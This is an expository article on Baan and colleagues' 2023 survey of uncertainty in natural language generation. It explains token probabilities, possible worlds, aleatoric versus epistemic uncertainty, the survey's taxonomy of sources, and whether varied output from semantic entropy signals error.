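# "Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation: From Theory to Applications", the 2023 survey by Baan, Daheim, Ilia, Ulmer and colleagues

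## The survey, its authors and its account of uncertainty

Natural language generation is the production of text by machine, as in translation, summarisation, dialogue or question answering. A prompt, the input to such a system, often has more than one good response. Ulmer's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of translating "the doctor is here" into Spanish. The translation must specify the doctor's gender, which the English leaves out, so "el doctor está aquí" and "la doctora está aquí" are equally correct. In other cases the system has learned too little to respond well. Research on uncertainty tries to express both kinds of uncertainty in a form that a program or its user can act on, for instance by withholding an unreliable answer or asking whether the doctor is a man or a woman.

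*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation: From Theory to Applications* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on the topic and proposes a way to organise it. The paper has ten authors. Joris Baan, Nico Daheim, Evgenia Ilia and Dennis Ulmer contributed equally and are listed first, followed by Haau-Sing Li, Raquel Fernández, Barbara Plank, Rico Sennrich, Chrysoula Zerva and Wilker Aziz. They began the work at a workshop held by ELLIS, a European network for machine-learning research, at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and posted it on the arXiv preprint server on 28 July 2023. They set out to fill a gap, since other surveys covered uncertainty or text generation but not both. They acknowledge one exception, a concurrent survey by Hu and colleagues (2023). They want generation systems to signal when they are likely to be wrong, and also to support the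 range of views, backgrounds and writing styles among the people who use them. These aims involve different treatments of uncertainty, as a warning in the first case and as something worth keeping in the second.

The survey seems to have remained a preprint. Ulmer's thesis, dated June 2024, lists it as "Under review, 2024". The dblp bibliography page *Dennis Ulmer*, last updated in August 2025, lists only the preprint version. The page of the same name in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's main conferences, runs into 2026 and does not include the survey. A journal version could still exist elsewhere.

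Ulmer wrote the thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen and listed the survey among the papers it does not discuss in detail, either because Ulmer was not the main author or because they fitted the topic poorly. The thesis still reprints the survey's diagram of how a speaker gets from a prompt to a response, and it defines uncertainty similarly, as not knowing which of several competing states of the world is true. It then covers experimental design, text classification in Danish, English and Finnish, and two of Ulmer's own methods for generated text. Its background chapter explains the statistics at textbook length, which helps with the more compressed parts of the survey.

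### From token probabilities to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

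Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the last token marks the end of the text. Suppose the prompt asks who was president of the United States in 2023, and the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.23 as the first token, "Biden" 0.98 after "Joe", and the end marker 0.98 after "Joe Biden" (the numbers are invented). The response "Joe Biden" then has probability 0.23 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.22. The probabilities of all possible responses, calculated the same way, make up the model's predictive distribution. The distribution can't be listed in full because there are infinitely many possible responses, but the token probabilities determine the probability of each one.

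Decoding turns the model's distribution over responses into the single response a user wants. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends several partial responses at once and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Baan and colleagues treat decoding as a decision under uncertainty, and they point out that searching for the single most probable response discards much of the information in the distribution. For example, two models can have the same most probable response even if one assigns it nearly all the probability and the other assigns it very little.

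### Possible worlds

Before introducing probability, the survey's formal account of uncertainty describes an agent, which is a person or program with limited knowledge. Several possible worlds are compatible with what the agent knows, and it cannot tell which is the actual one. A possible world is one complete way things could be, as far as the task is concerned. There are two for a coin toss, and one for each response a question-answering agent might have to give. Learning something rules out worlds, and an agent with only one left has no uncertainty.

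On this account, a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "The coin shows heads" is a set with one member. "The answer is Joe Biden", the survey's own example, is a much larger set because many different sentences give that answer.

The agent will usually find some propositions more plausible than others. A bare measure of plausibility has to satisfy very little: if every world in A is also in B, then A cannot be more plausible than B. Such a measure may do no more than rank propositions, and it may leave some pairs without any ranking. Probability is a stricter version. It gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1 and gives the set of all worlds exactly 1. It also requires that when two propositions have no world in common, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of the two. That last rule is what makes it useful for text. Continuing the invented example:

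| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Joe Biden" | 0.22 |
| "The president was Joe Biden" | 0.20 |
| "It was Biden" | 0.14 |
| "Biden, the 46th president" | 0.09 |
| "Donald Trump" | 0.25 |
| "I am not sure" | 0.06 |
| All other strings | 0.04 |

The proposition "the answer is Joe Biden" covers the first four rows, so its probability is 0.22 + 0.20 + 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.65. But the most probable single string is "Donald Trump". A decoder that looks for the most probable string therefore returns the wrong answer, because the right answer's probability is split among several wordings and the wrong answer's is not.

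So it seems better to compare propositions than strings. This requires deciding which strings belong together, and Baan and colleagues concede that defining these sets is not trivial. "Biden, I think" probably belongs with the first four rows if the question is who was president, but it doesn't if the question is how sure the speaker is.

### Learning with and without doubt about the parameters

The probabilities come from training, and two statistical traditions differ on what training should produce. Frequentist statistics treats a probability as the relative frequency of an event over many repetitions, so a parameter, such as a coin's chance of heads, is a fixed but unknown number. Bayesian statistics treats a probability as a degree of belief, so the parameter can have its own probability distribution.

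Ulmer explains the difference with a coin that lands heads twice in five flips. Maximum likelihood, the standard frequentist method, picks the chance of heads, $\theta$, that makes the observed flips most probable. The likelihood is $\theta^2(1-\theta)^3$, which peaks at $\theta = 0.4$, so that is the estimate. Training a language model usually follows the same method, with an optimiser adjusting the parameters, often billions of them, to make the training text more probable.

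A Bayesian starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses belief before any flips, and revises it with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The result, called the posterior, is also a distribution over $\theta$. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely under the prior, two heads and three tails give a posterior with a mean of 3/7, about 0.43, and a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is wide because there were only five flips.

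If the coin instead lands heads 200 times in 500, the standard deviation of the posterior falls to about 0.02, but the maximum likelihood estimate is still 0.4. Nothing in the fitted model shows that the second estimate is based on a hundred times as much evidence as the first. In this sense, a model fitted by maximum likelihood does not represent uncertainty about its own parameters.

Frequentists can express that doubt, but only with methods separate from the fitted model. A 95% confidence interval is a range constructed so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. A statistician can construct one by repeating the experiment, re-sampling the existing data to imitate repetition, or using a known formula for how the estimate varies. Repeating the experiment is easy with a coin, but with a large language model each repetition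 would require another training run.

The consequence for prediction is easiest to see in the Bayesian formula for a new response:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The integral averages the predictions of all parameter settings, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. If a model has only one fitted setting $\hat\theta$, that setting gets all the weight and the integral reduces to $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$. In the survey's terms, the model's possible worlds include alternative responses but not alternative parameters. The probability of 0.65 for Biden therefore assumes that the fitted parameters are the right ones. For this reason, Baan and colleagues do not find it obvious that the predictive distribution should indicate a model's errors, though researchers often use it that way.

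Bayesian learning preserves uncertainty about a model's parameters, but it requires an integral that nobody can solve exactly for a neural network. Researchers therefore approximate it by averaging over a few parameter settings. They often get these settings from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Ulmer warns that samples from approximate methods may represent the true posterior badly. If they do, the resulting estimate of parameter uncertainty will be unreliable.

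### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as commonly defined

The integral has two factors, and a popular distinction comes from reading them separately. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, is the uncertainty left in $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ when the parameters are known. In common usage it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and no amount of further data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, sits in $p(\theta \mid D)$. It comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate. (Ulmer also calls the two data uncertainty and model uncertainty. The survey uses those phrases for its own two groups of sources, so the older names are safer here.)

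To measure them, researchers use entropy, which is a number for how spread out a distribution is:

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

With the logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has entropy 0, and an even choice between two outcomes has entropy 1. The standard formula splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D)}\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D)}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I\big[y; \theta \mid x, D\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

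The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. The left side is the entropy of the average prediction, while the first term on the right is the average entropy of each setting's prediction. The difference between them is the mutual information $I$ between output and parameters, which is how much one would expect to learn about the parameters from being told the correct output. If all settings make the same prediction, the difference is zero because the output gives no evidence for one over another, and it grows as the settings' predictions disagree more.

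Suppose a model has two equally weighted parameter settings for a yes/no question. Setting A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and setting B gives it 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, so total entropy is 1 bit. Each setting has an entropy of $-(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1)$, about 0.47 bits, so their average is also 0.47. The mutual information is the remaining 0.53 bits. If further data ruled out setting B, those 0.53 bits would disappear and the 0.47 would stay. If both settings instead gave "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total would again be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric, and choosing between the settings would not reduce it. Someone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell the two cases apart.

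Applying the formula to text requires care. With a single fitted model, the mutual information is zero regardless of what the model has learned, because there is no second set of parameters whose predictions could differ. The formula then counts all of the model's uncertainty as aleatoric, even the part that comes from ignorance.

The result also depends on the choice of possible worlds. For example, setting A might always produce "Joe Biden" and setting B might always produce "It was Biden". If the possible worlds are strings, each setting has an entropy of 0 and their average has an entropy of 1 bit, so the formula gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, even though both responses name the same president. If the possible worlds are propositions, the formula gives zero.

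Both problems concern how people apply the formula. Baan and colleagues go further and object to the pair of terms itself, arguing that it ties the source of an uncertainty to whether it can be reduced.

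## Sources of uncertainty and the dispute over aleatoric and epistemic

The objection starts from a list of sources of uncertainty about a response, which Baan and colleagues put in two groups. Data uncertainty comes from human language and how people collect it, while model uncertainty comes from how people build and train a system.

### From one prompt to many responses

Baan and colleagues use a "double triangle of language production" to explain why people respond differently to the same prompt. It extends the triangle of reference, a 1923 diagram by Ogden and Richards that relates words to thoughts and things. A speaker infers a meaning from the input, decides what meaning to convey in reply, and puts it into words. Each step can have several outcomes, and neither meaning appears in the data.

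People may infer different meanings from the same input because it is ambiguous, complex or contains errors. The phrase "I have a date", one of the survey's examples, is ambiguous because it could refer to a romantic appointment, a piece of fruit or a day fixed for some event. Rare words, or a picture with many things in it, are harder to process, so people may interpret them differently. Errors can have the same effect, as in "I have a dat", which could be about a date or data.

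Suppose the reader settles on the romantic appointment. One person might congratulate the friend, another might ask who the date is with, and a third might suggest meeting somewhere public. How much these intended meanings vary depends on how open-ended the task is. Conversation allows many, but a translator has almost no choice because the meaning of the input determines what to convey. The variation also depends on the speaker's perspective. For example, Baan and colleagues note that answers to whether people should have guns at home will differ with geography and social background.

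Someone who has decided to ask who the date is with can still write "Who with?" or "Who are you seeing?". People think of different words and constructions, and producing language takes effort, so some replies will contain mistakes.

A probability distribution over strings mixes all of this together. Knowing which step an uncertainty comes from would be useful in practice, because a system could then ask which kind of date the friend means, adapt its reply to the person, and ignore differences that are only in the wording.

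The survey groups three sources of uncertainty under the model. Model specification is uncertainty about the design, including the architecture, the number of parameters and the decoding algorithm. Parameter estimation is uncertainty about the right parameter values for a given design, which depend on factors such as the training objective, the length of training and the random starting point. Distribution shift is uncertainty that arises when a system is used on data unlike its training data. The inputs may change, as when a system trained on news has to summarise medical records, or the right response to the same input may change, as when a country elects a new president.

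### Two dimensions and two counterexamples

The usual terms tie data to irreducible uncertainty and models to reducible uncertainty, but Baan and colleagues argue that source and reducibility are separate dimensions for most sources, if not all. Their taxonomy puts data and model on the horizontal axis and reducibility on the vertical one, and a practitioner's decisions can move a source up or down. There are then four combinations, and the usual terms cover only two:

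| | Reducible | Not reducible |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Variation caused by annotator guidelines | Aleatoric uncertainty, as commonly defined |
| **Model** | Epistemic uncertainty, as commonly defined | Parameter uncertainty that nobody represents |

The other two cells contain the survey's counterexamples. The one about guidelines is convincing. If nobody tells annotators how long a summary should be, some will write a sentence and others a paragraph. This variation is in the data, but telling annotators to write one sentence would remove most of it.

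Confusing the dimensions can also lead people to call uncertainty irreducible while proposing a way to reduce it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, cite a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues that detects ambiguous questions by measuring how much uncertainty disappears when a question is clarified. Hou and colleagues call that amount aleatoric because it comes from the data, but then suggest reducing it by asking the user.

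A defender of the usual terms could reply that new guidelines create a new task. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define the terms relative to a fixed setting, which consists of the possible inputs and outputs, the candidate models and the distribution that produces the data. In their example, two classes overlap when a learner sees one feature of each example, but the overlap, which is aleatoric in that setting, disappears when the learner also sees a second feature. They conclude that neither term is absolute, and quote a 2009 article by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen in the engineering journal *Structural Safety*, which makes the same point about models in general. So in a leading defence of the distinction, Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what one is allowed to change.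 The survey's complaint then applies mainly to people who use the terms without saying what they are holding fixed.

The counterexample about parameters is weaker. Baan and colleagues say that parameter uncertainty cannot be reduced if it is not among the agent's possible worlds. But someone who estimates a coin's chance of heads by maximum likelihood tends to get closer to the truth with more flips, even without representing any doubt about the estimate. The claim holds only if uncertainty is defined, as in the survey, as something the agent represents. It would be safer to say that nobody can deliberately target an uncertainty they don't represent, for example by choosing the training data that would reduce it most.

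Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, credits the survey with separating the source of uncertainty from whether it can be reduced, and gives a better example of the difference. In everyday terms, a machine has two buttons. Button 0 gives a fair coin flip on each press. Button 1 gives the same result every time, either heads or tails, depending on a hidden switch that someone set at random. A learner sees only presses of button 0 and has to predict button 1. The learner has one bit of uncertainty, entirely about the switch, so all of it counts as epistemic under the standard entropy formula. Seeing more presses of button 0 won't reduce this uncertainty, but seeing one press of button 1 will remove it.

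Young also analyses a noisy version. If button 1 shows the switch's setting only 90% of the time, the epistemic part is 0.53 bits, and pressing button 0 still has no effect on it. Ten presses of button 1 reduce it to below 0.01 bits on average. When the training data include a small share of button 1 presses, the uncertainty eventually shrinks, but the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that share.

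Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot always be both the mutual-information term in the formula and the part that more training data removes, so Young divides it into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. One objection is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily more of the same. Young answers that this already makes reducibility depend on which data are available, and that many working systems rely on the narrower meaning, for instance by collecting more data from the same distribution when epistemic uncertainty is high.

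### Contradictory definitions and follow-up questions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, point out that researchers don't agree on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. They list seven schools of thought, some of which contradict each other even in very simple cases.

A learner answering a yes/no question might have narrowed its models down to two, one certain the answer is yes and the other certain it is no. How much epistemic uncertainty it has depends on the definition. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between models, it is at its maximum, with a mutual information of 1 bit when the models are weighted equally. If it is the number of models not yet ruled out, it is close to zero, because only two remain. On a third definition, it depends on how much training data lies near the question.

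A learner that has ruled out nothing, and treats every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a mutual information of only about 0.28 bits. The learner with two models is therefore more uncertain than this one when measured by disagreement, but less uncertain when measured by the number of models. Both measures describe something real, because the learner with two models has already learned a great deal and would still learn the most from seeing the answer. The example shows that one name is used for two quantities, but not that either quantity is incoherent.

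The term "aleatoric" has a similar problem. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curved model could.

Kirchhof and colleagues think the distinction breaks down further with chatbots. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. That message alone limits how certain the chatbot can be of the date, so its remaining doubt looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the same doubt reducible. Kirchhof and colleagues apply an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to suggest that the doubt is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions and aleatoric after that, unless it finds another question to ask. On this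 view, people use the labels only to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's approach could handle the example by treating the conversation before and after the answer as different inputs. That is consistent, but it doesn't much help a designer decide whether the chatbot should ask.

### Whether reducibility can be measured

If reducibility depends on what a practitioner can and will do, the survey's vertical axis may not measure anything. A company that can question its users and a researcher with a fixed dataset would put the same ambiguity at different heights. The survey gives no unit for the axis and no procedure for placing a source on it.

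The horizontal axis, which separates data from model, isn't exact either. A spelling error is in the data, but its effect depends on the model. A system that reads characters may recognise "presidnet", while one that stores a representation for each whole word may have none for it. Baan and colleagues say that the boundary is "not always clear cut". Kirchhof and colleagues quote those words as a reason for replacing the aleatoric–epistemic distinction, but in the survey they are a caveat about its own division between data and model.

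Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a way to put numbers on reducibility. They start with a decision and a loss function, which says how bad each action would be in each possible state of the world. Uncertainty is then the loss that an agent expects from the action it considers best:

$$h[p_n(z)] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}[\ell(a,z)]$$

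Here $z$ is the unknown fact, $p_n(z)$ is the agent's belief about it after $n$ observations, $a$ is an action and $\ell$ is the loss. If the task is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, this quantity is entropy. If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, it is variance. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty when the agent collects $m$ new observations under a plan $\pi$:

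$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m) = \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_n(z)] - h[p_{n+m}(z)]\big]$$

The average is over the data that the plan might really produce, and letting $m$ go to infinity gives the whole reducible part.

Take the translation of "the doctor is here" into Spanish, with a loss of 1 for the wrong gender and 0 for the right one. If the two genders are equally likely, the uncertainty is 0.5. A plan to ask the user would bring it to 0. A plan to train on more sentences of the same kind, with the same even split of genders, would leave it at 0.5. Asking therefore has a reducibility of 0.5 and further training has none, even though the prompt and the model are the same. (Bickford Smith and colleagues mostly discuss training data, but they count learning from text in a prompt as a way of updating, so a user's answer seems to qualify.)

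This makes the survey's vertical axis measurable in principle, with a separate value for each plan. In practice, nobody can collect infinite data, and an agent usually doesn't know what new data would show, so it has to simulate them with its own model. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the resulting estimates can be badly wrong when the model has seen little data, which is when the estimates would be most useful. They recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data instead of trying to divide all uncertainty into two parts.

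Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reach a similar position but keep the word "epistemic", which they redefine to mean reducible by an available experiment. An experiment could be a clarifying question, a new prompt template or a different set of examples in the prompt. This approach still requires someone to list the possible sources of uncertainty beforehand, as the survey does.

### The case for keeping the two terms

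Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who doesn't speak Swahili may be exactly as unsure of the answer as of a coin flip, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. The difference matters if the person can delay the decision or look for more information, but not if they have to answer immediately.

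One such situation is active learning, in which a system chooses the examples it wants people to label. Choosing by total entropy could give annotators questions that have no single answer. Mutual information favours questions on which plausible models disagree, where a label would rule some of them out. Researchers call this score BALD when they use it to choose data. In experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, BALD chose better training data than total entropy did, even though it was a worse estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run. They suggest that BALD works because it tracks what the next few labels will reveal about the parameters. Its success at choosing data is therefore a poor reason to call it the reducible part of uncertainty.

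Others keep the terms as a rough guide. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to separate natural variability in data from gaps in a model's knowledge, such as those of a mostly English model working in a language with little training text. *JUCAL* (2026), on classification, uses them as aids to intuition rather than precise definitions, and acknowledges that measuring extra features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Even Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms are useful for conveying an idea quickly and for choosing training data, but they ask authors to specify exactly what they mean by them.

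### Which parts of the scheme later taxonomies share

Taxonomies from 2026 mostly share the survey's view that it helps to name specific sources, but they list fewer. The survey's influence is clearest in *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), which cites it and distinguishes three sources: input ambiguity, output variability and limits of the model's knowledge. Goloburda and colleagues chose these because they are common, can be isolated in a dataset and call for different actions. For example, a model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but search or decline to answer when it lacks knowledge. In the survey's terms, input ambiguity belongs to the step from input to inferred meaning, and output variability to the step from inferred to intended meaning. The 2026 paper omits differences in wording as a source because methods that group responses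 by meaning can largely remove them.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, also match each source to a remedy, but their measure of input ambiguity shows how easily uncertainty from the data is confused with uncertainty from the model. They paraphrase a prompt without changing its meaning and check whether the meaning of the responses changes. Neither "The doctor is here" nor "The doctor has arrived" specifies the doctor's gender, so a translator that always chose "el doctor" would score zero even though the prompt is ambiguous. The score measures the model's sensitivity to phrasing, not the prompt's ambiguity. Taparia and colleagues do acknowledge that their sources overlap and don't add up to a total.

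They also treat randomness in decoding as a separate source, whereas the survey lists the decoding algorithm under model specification. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) also separate it. This seems sensible, since a user can often change the decoding settings without retraining anything. Herbold and Lemmerich add a source after the end of the double triangle, because the person or program that reads a response may interpret it in more than one way. Herbold and Lemmerich drop the aleatoric–epistemic distinction and ask analysts to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they vary.

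The argument about two dimensions has had a more mixed reception. Ou and colleagues call the old distinction too crude, but still describe aleatoric uncertainty as data uncertainty that is typically irreducible. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts sources into data and modelling, then maps these onto aleatoric and epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates the source of an uncertainty from its nature, but it divides sources into statistical and systematic, as physicists do. One of the four resulting combinations, statistical and aleatoric, is impossible by definition, because statistical uncertainty shrinks as a sample grows and aleatoric uncertainty doesn't. The two dimensions therefore aren't fully independent, at least with these categories.

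### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is about how to define terms, which no experiment can settle. Young's proof means that authors can't define epistemic uncertainty both as mutual information and as whatever more training data removes. If they choose one definition and say which actions count as reducing the uncertainty, little remains of the disagreement between the survey and Hüllermeier and Waegeman.

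Experiments could show which labels are more useful. One could try several remedies on each of a varied set of prompts, such as a clarifying question, a document search, more training data of the same kind and training data of a different kind, then record how much each remedy reduces the expected loss and what resources it requires. If an aleatoric score and an epistemic score predict the best remedy as well as a list of named sources does, two terms are enough. The longer list is worth using if the two scores often lead a system to give up on a prompt that one question would have clarified.

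## Many valid answers: whether varied output signals error

When a system samples several responses to one prompt and they disagree, the model may not know the answer, or the prompt may have several good ones. Researchers often use a score called semantic entropy, which treats disagreement in meaning as a sign of likely error. Baan and colleagues accept that the score predicts errors in question answering, but object that it doesn't separate uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model. They argue that people give many valid responses to the same prompt, for the reasons in the double triangle, so disagreement alone is weak evidence that a response is wrong.

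### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the score. They sample several responses to a prompt, usually ten. A smaller language model then checks each pair, and puts two responses in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together on this test. Finally they add up the probabilities within each group and calculate the entropy over groups:

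$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is a group of responses that share one meaning, and $s$ is a response in that group. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two Paris responses leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second response were "Rome", there would be no matching responses to group, and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

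The case for semantic entropy is strongest when a question has one right answer. Responses with different meanings can't then all be right, so if the samples differ in meaning, some must be wrong. Kuhn and colleagues tested the score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. When the model answered correctly, its ten samples had 1.89 different meanings on average, compared with 3.89 when it answered wrongly. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. It ranges from 0.5 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage.

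In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues extended the tests to 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. They also showed that counting the samples in each group works about as well as adding up their probabilities, so researchers can use the method on models whose developers hide the probabilities.

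Farquhar and colleagues (2024) claim only that semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, those where the answer changes with the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might name the right protein variant in some samples and a wrong one in others. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, so its semantic entropy will be low.

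Farquhar and colleagues say they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as aleatoric, which fits the standard formula, since the score uses a single fitted model. Using an aleatoric quantity to detect gaps in knowledge makes sense for questions with one right answer, because nothing in the data should then make the model's answers vary in meaning.

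Longer texts can differ without any of them being wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence of a biography, one version might cover the person's family and another their profession. They therefore split each biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers. This in effect turned an open-ended task into many questions with one answer each.

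### Two prompts with the same score

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, compare the question about France with "What is a date?". Both of them also worked on the survey. The samples below are invented, but they show the problem:

| Prompt | Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Share of adequate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | 4 Paris, 3 Lyon, 3 Marseille | 1.09 nats | 0.4 |
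| "What is a date?" | 4 a fruit, 3 a day in the calendar, 3 a romantic meeting | 1.09 nats | 1.0 |
| "What is the capital of France?" | 10 Lyon | 0 nats | 0 |

In the first two rows, the entropy is $-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3)$, about 1.09. The score depends only on the sizes of the groups, so no threshold can accept the responses about dates and reject the ones about France. The last row gets the best possible score even though none of its responses are correct.

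### How much people vary, and how much models do

One way to decide whether a model's responses vary too much is to compare them with people's. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) did this in *What Comes Next?*, using the term "production variability" for the differences among texts that people produce for the same prompt. Four of the five researchers also worked on the survey. The study covers four tasks with at least five human texts per input: translation from English into German, sentence simplification, story writing and conversation.

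They measured the distance between two texts in three ways. The lexical distance is the share of words, or short sequences of words, that the texts don't have in common. The syntactic distance does the same with parts of speech, and the semantic distance compares numerical representations of meaning. For each input $x$ and distance $k$, they then compared the average distance between two model samples with the average between two human texts:

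$$\Delta_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[k(\hat{Y}, \hat{Y}')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[k(Y, Y')\big]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ and $\hat{Y}'$ are samples from the model, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are texts by people. A positive result means the model varies more than people do. The models varied too little in translation and simplification, but too much in stories and conversation. Changing the decoding algorithm made little difference.

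Giulianelli and colleagues' own data give some reason to doubt their description of human variation as "irreducible". The simplifications varied more in grammar than the translations did, probably because the instructions asked writers to try different kinds of rewriting. In the conversation task, the instructions told annotators to avoid short, generic replies. Different instructions would presumably have produced different amounts of variation, in line with the survey's argument about annotator guidelines.

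The findings about models are now mainly of historical interest. The story writer was a version of GPT-2, whereas today's chat models go through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, and tend to vary too little on open-ended tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined small models on 53 story prompts from the same Reddit collection, with 50 human stories per prompt, and describes a "diversity gap" that opens up with instruction tuning. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models, which have not had this training, gave much more varied replies in Reddit conversations than models tuned for instructions or reasoning. *Beyond One Output* (2026) cites two further collections of open-ended prompts on which models often repeat themselves and one another.

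*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 67 linguistic features in human and machine text. The models mostly varied less than people in four of five kinds of writing and speech, but more in spoken conversation. The paper compared whole collections of text rather than several responses to one prompt, so it doesn't directly update the 2023 results.

If training has made a model give nearly the same response every time, its semantic entropy will be low whether or not the response is right.

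### What happens to the scores

Goloburda and colleagues tested how much the number of valid answers affects uncertainty scores. They wrote three versions of each question, one with a single valid answer, one with several, and one that is ambiguous. One of their questions with several answers asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A single-answer version could ask which faction supported the king, and an ambiguous version could ask which faction won without naming the war. They built 539 triplets, which human annotators checked, and tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models.

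Their measure is the prediction–rejection ratio, which is based on how the accuracy of the remaining responses improves as one discards responses, starting with the most uncertain. Discarding at random gives 0, and discarding every wrong response first gives 1. Averaged over the five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one answer and 0.429 on questions with several. All 16 scores were lower on questions with several answers, and the largest drop, from 0.611 to 0.262, was for the models' own confidence, expressed in words.

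A short calculation explains the drop for semantic entropy. Suppose a model knows $N$ valid answers and gives each the same probability, $1/N$. Then

$$SE = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N} \log \frac{1}{N} = \log N$$

When a model's answers are all valid and equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats for two answers and 2.30 for ten. A model that is evenly split between a right answer and a wrong one also scores 0.69, so by this measure it looks more reliable than the model with ten valid answers, which is never wrong. Scores based on the probability of a single response have the same problem, because each of $N$ equally likely answers scores $-\log(1/N) = \log N$.

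Ambiguous prompts cause the opposite error. The models almost never asked what the user meant. They usually chose one interpretation, though nothing in the prompt justified it, and answered consistently, so the samples fell into one group and the entropy was low. On a mixture of ambiguous and single-answer questions, semantic entropy's score dropped to 0.444, partly because a response to an ambiguous question was marked correct only if it asked for clarification.

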